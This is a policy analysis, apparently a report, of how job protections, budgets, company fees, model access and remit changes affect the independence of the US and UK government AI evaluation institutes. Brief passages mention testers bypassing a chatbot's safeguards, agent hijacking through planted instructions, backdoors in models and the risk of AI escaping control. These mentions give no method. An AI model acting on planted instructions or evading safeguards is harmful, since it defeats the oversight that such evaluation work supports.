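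Rock-Torcivia (2026) explains in *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* that employees in the category can lose their jobs without advance notice, a plan to improve their performance or a chance to respond. They can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. If they face retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, their own agency now investigates the complaint instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. They can still sue over discrimination or retaliation, but a lawsuit is much slower and more expensive than an appeal.

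Whether this reaches AI evaluators depends on what counts as influencing policy. The affected NIST posts named by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) are senior policy advisers. Someone who builds cyber ranges and counts successful attacks seems to be outside the category. But Bednar found epidemiologists and health scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list, and could not tell from it what policy work, if any, they did. He expects further lists, and thinks the administration kept the first one short to improve its chances in court. In August, agencies were already advertising new jobs in the category or planning to (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*).

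CAISSI's best people are more likely to stay and learn if somebody uses their findings. But the more a tester advises the White House on what to do about a model, the easier it becomes to describe the job as policy-influencing and remove its protection. Congress could prevent this for testing jobs by stating in CAISSI's statute that designing, running and reporting tests is not policy work. Only staff who advise on policy would then be at risk.

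The administration has also dismissed people without using the new category. In these "Article II" firings, it relies on the part of the Constitution that gives the president executive power and ignores the procedures in civil service law. If the courts accept this argument, even a permanent, fully protected tester could be fired by letter. The argument has met resistance so far. In October, in the case of a dismissed federal prosecutor, Judge Jesse Furman wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). On 4 December, Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that a similar case could go ahead. Higher courts may still disagree, especially since the Supreme Court wrote broadly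 about the president's subordinates in *Slaughter*.

### Britain's civil service and UK AISI's contracts

British evaluators are civil servants too, but politicians are less involved in choosing them. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint officials on merit after fair and open competition, with some exceptions for temporary and specialist posts. A code of conduct requires them to serve any government equally well. Career managers normally decide whom to hire and dismiss, and a new government keeps nearly all the staff of the old one.

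A dismissed civil servant can go to an employment tribunal, but normally only after two years in the job. From January 2027 the qualifying period will be six months, which will help UK AISI because it hires many new people. Employees who suffer for whistleblowing are protected from their first day. Tribunals usually award money and rarely give people their jobs back, so a minister who is willing to pay can still get rid of someone.

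Convention also protects the top posts less than it used to. When Kwasi Kwarteng became chancellor in September 2022, he removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, and no law prevented him from doing so. About two weeks later, he announced tax cuts without a forecast from the OBR. Transformer reported that UK AISI came under an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency.

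UK AISI has often advertised technical jobs as fixed-term appointments of two or three years. In Britain, letting such a contract expire is legally a dismissal, so an employee who has served long enough can challenge it. An American whose term appointment expires generally cannot appeal. British staff therefore have more protection, though a department can still defend its decision by showing that the work has ended or the money has run out.

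Pay gives managers another way to put pressure on British evaluators. In job adverts from around 2025, the institute's top package of £145,000 consisted of a base salary of £68,770 and a technical allowance of £76,230. An employer can usually withdraw an allowance more easily than it can cut a salary. If the government decided that a team no longer needed the allowance, its senior members would lose more than half their pay and would probably leave without anyone having to dismiss them.

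### Fast hiring and weak protection

Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days on average, and few AI experts want to wait that long. Agencies therefore use short contracts, staff loans and other special arrangements, which are quicker but often offer less job security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

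Tours of duty suit people who want to return to research, and they keep an evaluation body's skills up to date. But if CAISSI had 30 testers on two-year contracts with evenly spread expiry dates, 15 contracts would expire each year. A secretary who refused to renew any of them could halve the staff in a year and blame the budget. With four-year contracts, only seven or eight would expire each year, and much of the team would still be there when the secretary left.

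The government can sometimes hire quickly without this weakness. Under "direct hire" authority, for example, an agency can skip some of the usual steps for ranking applicants, but the person it hires still gets a permanent job with full rights after probation. Contracts for people who want only a short stay could guarantee pay for the whole period unless the employee commits misconduct. Career scientists could decide on renewals, so that a tester would not have to please a political appointee to stay for another two years. These protections make it harder to remove someone who is bad at the job, which is a serious drawback for a team of 30.

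### What happens when politicians choose the managers

David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) is the best-known test of whether political appointees manage as well as career officials. Lewis used the grades, from 0 to 100, that the George W. Bush administration gave about 600 federal programmes for their purpose, planning, management and results. Programmes run by appointees scored roughly five points lower than those run by career officials, after Lewis allowed for other differences between them.

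Appointees tended to have more education and more experience of managing businesses or non-profits, but neither was associated with better grades. Experience within the bureau and a longer time in the job were both associated with better grades, which suggests that an impressive career elsewhere does not make up for not knowing the organisation. The finding about time in the job is bad news for CAISSI, where three people held the top job in about three months.

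The grades measured management, though, and a well-managed office can still produce a biased report. Presidents may also send appointees to the programmes that are hardest to run. Lewis controlled for many of their features, but he couldn't assign managers at random. The Bush administration's own budget office awarded the grades, so they may reflect political judgments. Those judgments would probably favour the president's appointees, which makes the appointees' lower scores more convincing.

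Revenue forecasts are closer to evaluators' work than management grades are. In *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (2006), George Krause, David Lewis and James Douglas compared the forecasts of American state governments from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. In some states politicians chose both the head of the forecasting agency and the staff, in others both were chosen through a merit system, and in the rest one was chosen each way. Agencies that mixed the two methods produced more accurate forecasts than those that used only one.

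One possible explanation is that a politically chosen head asks about things that the professionals overlook, while staff with secure jobs can resist a request to change the numbers. If so, evaluation bodies could let a minister choose the director and give the testers strong protection. But the states didn't adopt their hiring systems at random, and those with mixed systems may have been better governed in other ways. Like the evidence from national budgets, the finding also applies better to interpreting tests than to scoring them.

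CAISI's leadership is now under political control, and some of its staff are better protected from dismissal than others. On this evidence, making the staff as easy to dismiss as the director would be a worse mistake than letting the secretary choose the director.

### Officials who disagree with the president

Staff with secure jobs stay when the government changes, so some of them will dislike the new president. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu measured how this affects performance. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with changes of president, but career civil servants did not. At any time, a sizeable share of career officials belonged to the party that did not hold the White House.

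To see whether this affected performance, they looked at procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. They compared the same officer's work under presidents of both parties, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability between officers. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns were higher by about 8% of the average overrun. If contracts normally went 10% over budget, those overseen by such an officer would go about 10.8% over.

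This is good evidence that protecting people who disagree with the president has a downside, but the downside looks modest. The pattern fits a loss of motivation better than deliberate sabotage. An administration that replaced every official who disagreed with it would have to weigh the savings against losing experienced staff every few years.

Low motivation could do more damage in AI testing than in procurement. Finding out what a model can do takes persistence, because evaluators have to try different tools, instructions and ways around its safeguards. A demoralised tester who gives up early will probably underestimate the model, so the result will look reassuring. But a tester who wants to embarrass a pro-AI president might work harder than usual to find a dangerous capability. The procurement study doesn't show which of these would happen more often.

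Staff who feel unable to influence policy may also leave. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, followed the careers of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly from agencies whose outlook was far from the new president's. Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) drew on a survey of federal executives and found that politicisation was associated with plans to leave and with less investment in expertise. The lower investment matches the prediction that people won't learn a skill when they doubt they'll be able to use it.

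AI testers can find another job more easily than most of these officials, so politicisation may drive them out faster. But they also leave for nonpolitical reasons, such as higher pay. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISSI without saying how many or why. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) cites a Partnership for Public Service estimate that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, but deliberate downsizing explains much of that loss. To find out whether political pressure drives experts out of CAISSI, someone would have to compare departures before and after specific interventions and ask people why they left.

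### The case for making dismissal easier

The administration's main argument is that the government can't get rid of bad employees. *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026), the order that put Schedule Policy/Career into effect, cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a serious underperformer. Two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed managers who performed badly.

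These figures describe what managers believe, which may be more pessimistic than the rules justify. They still point to a real problem, and it would badly hurt a small evaluation body, where two incompetent testers in a team of 30 could ruin several evaluations. Faster dismissal procedures would help, and they could still give the employee a quick hearing before somebody outside the agency. An agency that sacks a tester for poor work should be able to present the faulty work as evidence.

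A second worry is that staff use their jobs to pursue their own policies. OPM's rule targets employees who obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives" (quoted in Luhby 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has said that staff may disagree with the president as long as they don't try to thwart him. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* describes a post in which he also wrote that some officials "resist or slow-walk" the president's initiatives because they expect no consequences.

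Setting priorities is part of a president's job, so it may be reasonable to dismiss a tester who ignores them. But careful testing can look like deliberate delay. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a minister who wanted an earlier answer could have accused the engineers of stalling. An outside appeal lets someone with no stake in the result decide whether the delay was justified.

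OPM answers that the rule forbids loyalty tests, patronage and political discrimination, and that OPM will review agencies' decisions. But the president can fire OPM's director at will, so these safeguards give little protection to someone who has annoyed the White House. The June order also directs agencies to set aside a bonus pool for employees in the category. The same superiors can reward a cooperative official and dismiss an awkward one, and no outside tribunal checks either decision. Evaluation bodies have better ways to guard against staff with an agenda. For example, a second team can repeat important tests, which catches a biased result whoever produced it.

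### Staff from AI companies

The argument for being able to remove evaluators is strongest when they have ties to a developer. An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company may gain or lose money from a finding. A former employee who hopes to return to the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who left after a quarrel may be too harsh.

American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A tester who owned Anthropic shares would have to sell them or obtain a waiver before evaluating an Anthropic model. The same might apply to evaluating an OpenAI model, if the result could change the value of Anthropic's shares. The government can let new employees postpone the tax on shares they have to sell, but selling a stake in an unlisted company may require the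 company's cooperation.

Under a separate ethics rule, an official should stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can make an exception when its need for the official outweighs that doubt. The period is two years if the company gave the official an unusually large exit payment. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled in office. In Britain, departments require civil servants to declare their interests and can impose waiting periods or conditions on some who move to industry.

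These rules are better at identifying shareholdings and job negotiations than friendships or hopes of a future job. A tester can spend months thinking about joining a developer before the first interview. The rules can also leave too few testers for an evaluation. If six of 30 testers had left the same developer in the past year, a fifth of the team might have to stay out of every evaluation of its models. A director is harder to replace for a single test than an engineer.

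Burns's background could therefore have been a legitimate concern, since he came to CAISSI from Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI. The usual remedy would have been to make him sell any shares and have a deputy handle those companies' models for a time. This would have kept him from much of CAISSI's most important work, so the government could reasonably have preferred another candidate, but it should have considered this before offering him the job. If the worry had been about industry ties in general, it would probably have affected others too. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer describes as CAISSI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, although he had left several years before joining the government. A published rule that applied equally to former employees of every developer would protect the public against divided loyalties and make it harder for a politician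 to use them as an excuse.

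## Dependence on government money and company access

Evaluators with secure jobs still need money to build tests and access to the models they test. Governments supply most of the money and AI developers supply the models, so either can weaken an evaluation body without dismissing anyone or changing a result.

### How a budget controls evaluators without an order

Evaluators' budgets limit how many threats they can study. CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026) had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISSI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write basic standards, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned it in July 2025. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for 42 of them if CAISSI bought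 nothing else.

Running a finished test is cheap compared with building one. At the median price of $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000, whereas a team needed five months to build the range. A small budget therefore mainly limits the building of new tests.

Independence also depends on how long the funding lasts. A body with one year's money can't safely promise anyone a two-year contract, and its leaders have to ask the same politicians for more every year, perhaps just after publishing something the politicians disliked. Even if nobody threatens them, they can see that a harsh report in the month before a budget decision might reduce their funding.

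Congress and ministers can also attach conditions to funding. The spending deal for 2026 gave NIST "up to" $10 million for CAISI, with no guaranteed minimum, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The deal also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. Legislators are entitled to set such priorities, but if the money for testing Chinese models grew while the rest stayed flat, American developers would face a smaller share of the scrutiny without anybody having ordered it.

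Money can also arrive late. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending and forbids new projects, so any increase for CAISSI would have to wait. After Congress votes, the White House's Office of Management and Budget releases the money to agencies in instalments and can slow it down. In August 2025, President Trump moved to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while a lawsuit continued. Withholding a much smaller sum could harm a small body. A quarter of CAISSI's $10 million is the annual cost of seven technical staff.

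Congress has tried to limit such tactics. The 2026 deal barred agencies from cutting more than 5% of the staff or funding behind a programme without congressional approval. For CAISI, 5% of funding would be $500,000. The rule makes an open cut harder but does little to prevent slow payments.

### Comparing the American and British budgets

FedScoop reports that CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026 equalled what it received in each of the previous two fiscal years. The other $5 million was part of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to update their technology. The loan was for work that included building evaluation tools and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. That is narrower than CAISI's present job, but IFP counts the loan because the work overlaps.

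GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the money and quoted NIST's director at the time, who said it would "build the foundation" of the new institute. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reported that Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the one-time money but called for steady appropriations, after Congress had turned down her request for an extra $10 million.

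She was right to worry, because with the loan spent, CAISSI's funding falls by a third in 2027 unless Congress or the Commerce Department fills the gap, and no politician has to take responsibility for the cut. CAISSI can't count on a second loan, since the fund's power to make new investments was due to lapse on 30 September, according to FedScoop's *TMF wants to fund AI, faster permitting tech projects*. Agencies also have to repay what they borrow, and repaying this loan in full would cost CAISSI a whole year's appropriation. The executive had a large say over the original loan too, because the Office of Management and Budget helps to run the fund, according to MeriTalk's *TMF Invests $83.4M in 4 AI-Enabled Modernization Projects*.

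UK AISI has more money and can plan further ahead. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In October 2025 its parent department promised it £240 million for the period ending in 2029/30, according to DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. Over four years, that averages £60 million a year. A year later the government added £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced without saying how many years it would cover. (The two sums add up to £360 million, which is also the figure for total government backing in The Indian Express. This is a coincidence, since that profile appeared months before the second sum.)

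Comparisons of the two bodies' funding give different ratios because they count different things. Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, including the loan. Mint's *AI oversight* compared £66 million with the $10 million appropriation, a ratio of nearly nine at the table's exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| What the comparison counts | UK AISI | CAISSI | Ratio |
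|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget; appropriation plus half the loan | $88 million | $15 million | 5.9 to 1 |
| Yearly budget; appropriation only | $88 million | $10 million | 8.8 to 1 |
| Average of the four-year promise; appropriation only | $80 million | $10 million | 8 to 1 |

Britain's evaluator could spend about six times as much as CAISI in 2026, and the funding it could expect to continue was about eight times as large. The extra £120 million widens the gap, while the $27 million the president has requested for CAISI in 2027 would narrow it. These ratios don't adjust for the size of the two countries. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget.

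Ministers can cut UK AISI's funding. A British spending review is a plan that a chancellor can reopen, and Parliament still votes the money each year. But a cut would be visible, because anyone can compare a later budget with the published promise of £240 million. There is no such promise to compare against when a temporary loan runs out.

### Funding outside the annual budget

Congress can give agencies money that lasts longer than a year. The Senate's draft would let the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, keep $102 million of its $590 million available until September 2028. A similar clause would let CAISSI sign longer contracts and start slow projects. But Congress would have fewer chances to correct a badly run programme, and a later Congress could still take back any money CAISSI had not spent.

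The commerce secretary could act sooner. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which IFP considers roughly 70% flexible, and the department has another fund for one-off expenses. Using this money could rescue CAISSI within months, but it would also make CAISSI more dependent on the secretary, who could move the money back the following year.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) shows how far a country can go in removing an agency from the annual budget. Congress created the bureau in 2010 to police consumer lending and arranged for the Federal Reserve to fund it. The bureau's director requests the amount he or she considers reasonably necessary, up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve transfers the money. For more than a decade, this arrangement protected the bureau from members of Congress who wanted to deprive it of money. The Supreme Court upheld the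 arrangement in 2024.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but this did not protect it from a president who wanted to cut its funding. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also became the CFPB's acting head and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau had enough in reserve to need nothing for the next quarter. In July Congress lowered the cap on what the bureau could draw by almost half. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only out of profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none. A federal judge rejected this argument on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million for the bureau.

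The funding arrangement was weak because the money arrived only if the director asked for it, and the president chose the director. A version for AI evaluators should pay a fixed sum on a fixed date without requiring a request. Even then, a hostile director could leave the money unspent.

Several governments could instead pay into a common fund, so that no single government could close the testers down. This works best if each country's share is small, but international bodies usually ask rich countries to pay more. If a country that pays a quarter of the budget leaves, the result is a crisis. After Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth. American participation in an AI fund looks unlikely for now. Trump called the idea of worldwide AI regulation a "globalist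 scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Other countries could set up a fund without the United States, but they would still need access to American models.

IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit NIST Foundation to accept contributions from companies and philanthropists. The foundation could pay for fellowships or joint projects with industry, but IFP expects CAISSI's core work to still depend on appropriations. To replace them, a foundation that spent 4% of its capital each year would need an endowment of $375 million to provide CAISSI's 2026 budget, or $2.1 billion to provide the $84 million that IFP recommends, and many of the people who could give that much made their money in AI.

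### What drug-review fees can teach

Charging the companies is more realistic, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies since 1992. An application to sell a new drug now costs more than $4 million if it includes clinical data, and the company pays even if the FDA rejects the drug. Congress requires the fees to add to public money instead of replacing it. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to decide most applications by set deadlines.

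The fees paid for many more reviewers, and the typical wait for a standard new drug roughly halved between 1993 and 2001. The fees also reduce the effect of funding delays in Congress. During the shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with leftover fee money, although it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

The risks of company funding come from the terms attached to it. Every five years, the FDA negotiates its fees and deadlines with the industry before Congress renews them, so the companies under review help decide what counts as good performance. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA economists disputed the data, and the study can't prove that the deadlines caused the problems. Still, deadlines are a reasonable worry for AI testers too. If developers'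 fees came with a promise of results within two weeks, evaluators might drop the slow tests first.

Charging companies fees doesn't protect an agency from the executive either. In spring 2025 the administration cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it had spared drug reviewers, but it cut staff who supported them.

AI testers would depend more on each company's fees than the FDA does, because the FDA has hundreds of payers. If five developers split a budget of $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, and losing one would cost the testers a fifth of their income. A drug company also can't stop paying, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell its drugs. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme could stop paying after a bad report. Preventing this would require a law that makes the fee compulsory and sets it by a formula that doesn't depend on the test results.

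UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. An evaluation body that depended on Anthropic's fees would have a similar conflict, but could not remove it by selling shares.

### Testers also need models

Money can't replace access. Transformer points out that nobody at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISSI, and UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements as well. (The European Commission, with its power to evaluate general-purpose models, is in a stronger position.)

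In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The agreements also allow work in classified settings. Developers often supply models with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The companies had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's new directions, which shows that a change of government can alter the terms of access as well as the budget. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

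Companies cooperate with government evaluators partly because they learn about faults in their models. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the developers, who try to fix the faults. Transformer reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models listed faults found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. UK AISI's usefulness to the companies gives it some bargaining power.

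A developer can weaken a test without refusing it, by supplying an early version of the model, leaving the safeguards on or allowing very little time. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, long enough for only about six runs of median length on Zero Energy, one after another. It completed 12 because it could run several at once. An evaluation body with less computing power would have learned less from the same access. Even UK AISI receives no information about how developers train their models, so it can study a model's behaviour but can't check how training produced it.

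### The White House and UK AISI's access in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Business Standard, Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

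This reason is plausible, because a model that can break into networks is a security problem for any country whose networks it could attack. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American testers had finished testing it first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

It was only a request, but the companies had reason to take it seriously, because earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said that only certain American organisations had it. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, disclosed this to a parliamentary committee in September, adding that UK AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models.

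British ministers then lobbied for access. AI minister Kanishka Narayan later said they had worked with the US government and the developers for weeks, including at the United Nations and at a gathering hosted by the king in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

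The next day Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the talks had aimed "to retain access". The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had not mentioned Google, so his statement did not prove that the two companies at the centre of the dispute had resumed full cooperation. The November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra confirmed that OpenAI had, but there has been no such public confirmation for Anthropic's newest models.

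No British law on appointments, budgets or publication could have prevented this, because the pressure came from a foreign executive and reached UK AISI through private companies. Only British ministers were in a position to help. Narayan seemed to know how fragile the result was. He told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

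### Depending on the companies under test

Every alternative to the executive's money seems to make evaluators more dependent on AI developers. Fees, donations and free access all reduce evaluators' dependence on a minister, but they come from companies that want their models to do well in the evaluations.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive both £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab is separate from UK AISI and is meant to detect biological threats, so the credits do not fund evaluations of the companies donating them. Ministers could still be uneasy about a harsh report from UK AISI if a donor might respond by giving the lab less.

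The British trade body techUK, like OpenAI in the United States, had asked its government to give the testers more money, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* counts October's £120 million as a win. Good testing helps companies find faults and reassure customers. But lobbying for a tester's public budget is much safer than paying the tester directly, because a company can't withdraw public money after a bad result.

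Disclosure can reduce evaluators' dependence on companies for access. If an evaluation body published a list of the models it had requested, with the date and terms of each reply, a developer that refused would lose some public trust. De Zoete's letter did this for one model, and only after the fact. A regular list would also show when a government had asked a company to refuse.

### The clearinghouse proposal

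The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse to separate payment from testing. Developers that opt in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

There is good evidence for this part of the idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment published in 2013. For a random group of factories, auditors were picked at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a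 factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random.

Suppose two of eight accredited auditors are lenient. A developer that can choose its auditor will always pick a lenient one, but with random assignment it gets one only a quarter of the time. If two different auditors, both assigned at random, have to examine each model, the chance that both are lenient is 2/8 × 1/7, or about 4%. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends a similar "four-eyes principle", along with an industry fund managed by an outside organisation.

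The opt-in fee is the proposal's main weakness. Gujarat's factories could not avoid an audit, but the developer with the most to hide could stay out of the clearinghouse or leave after a bad report. Insurers or government buyers could make membership worthwhile by requiring an accredited audit. A legal requirement would be more reliable but harder to pass. The precedent from credit ratings is discouraging. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could no longer shop for a good rating, but the final law softened the plan and regulators never implemented it.

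The federation also argues that the *Slaughter* decision has made federal agencies less independent. This is a good reason to use private auditors, but the clearinghouse would be federal too, so a president who controlled its head could have an inconvenient auditor removed from the approved list. Fixed accreditation rules, a published draw for each assignment and a right of appeal would make this harder to hide.

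Private auditors could take over much of the routine testing, such as checking whether a model's safeguards resist common attacks. They are less suited to questions about nuclear or biological weapons, where a good test may depend on classified knowledge. Governments would still need to fund their own evaluators for that work.

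## Who decides what is tested and how

Politicians can shape the results of even a well-funded evaluation body with access to every model. Without changing any scores, they can set its remit, choose which models and risks it examines, pick the models it uses for comparison, or word the summary. They have a good claim to set the remit but almost none to pick the comparison models, because that choice is technical and can make the same score look good or bad.

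### Two changes of remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Kyle argued that Britain could benefit economically from AI only if it dealt with the serious risks, and that the new name described what the staff already did.

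He also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with its history. When Rishi Sunak founded it in 2023, he wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had even invited grant applications on social harms. The government did not answer when Meyer asked who would monitor bias instead. Ten days later, Kyle said in a statement that other parts of his department were handling it (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

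Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute objected to the closer ties with defence. Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that AISI still focused too narrowly on risk when it could have been helping people use AI.

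The institute's directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 about the danger of AI escaping human control, so Meyer was wrong to think that the institute had also stopped looking at this danger. Work on bias is the clearest loss, but some other work on social harms survived. UK AISI researchers contributed to a study of political persuasion by chatbots, with nearly 77,000 participants, which *Science* published in December 2025.

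The United States changed its evaluator's name and remit on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed body, CAISI, would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The department also told it to compare American AI with that of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last task is hard to reconcile with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could give foreign regulators a reason to act.

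Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the change as the old mission under a new name. Both were partly right. CAISI kept agent hijacking, in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent will read, as a key research area, and it continued to work on chemical risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. The government chose the subject.

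The models that the American institute reported on in public changed more. In late 2024 it published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it ran with its British counterpart. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, which included American models mainly for comparison. It continued to test American models under its agreements with developers.

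This followed an instruction in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, which told CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Officials had already been scoring Chinese models this way, according to a memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. The plan also ordered NIST to delete references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks, although CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation.

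Both governments turned towards security, but they gave opposite instructions about which countries' models to test. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that he had instructed UK AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", while Lutnick and the White House singled out models from one country. Singling out one country's models can produce a lopsided public record even if every test is fair.

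### Five evaluations of Chinese models

| Chinese models and publication date | American models compared | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, including security and political answers | DeepSeek behind on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 capability benchmarks and political answers | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
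| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 capability benchmarks and cost | About 8 months behind, but cheap |
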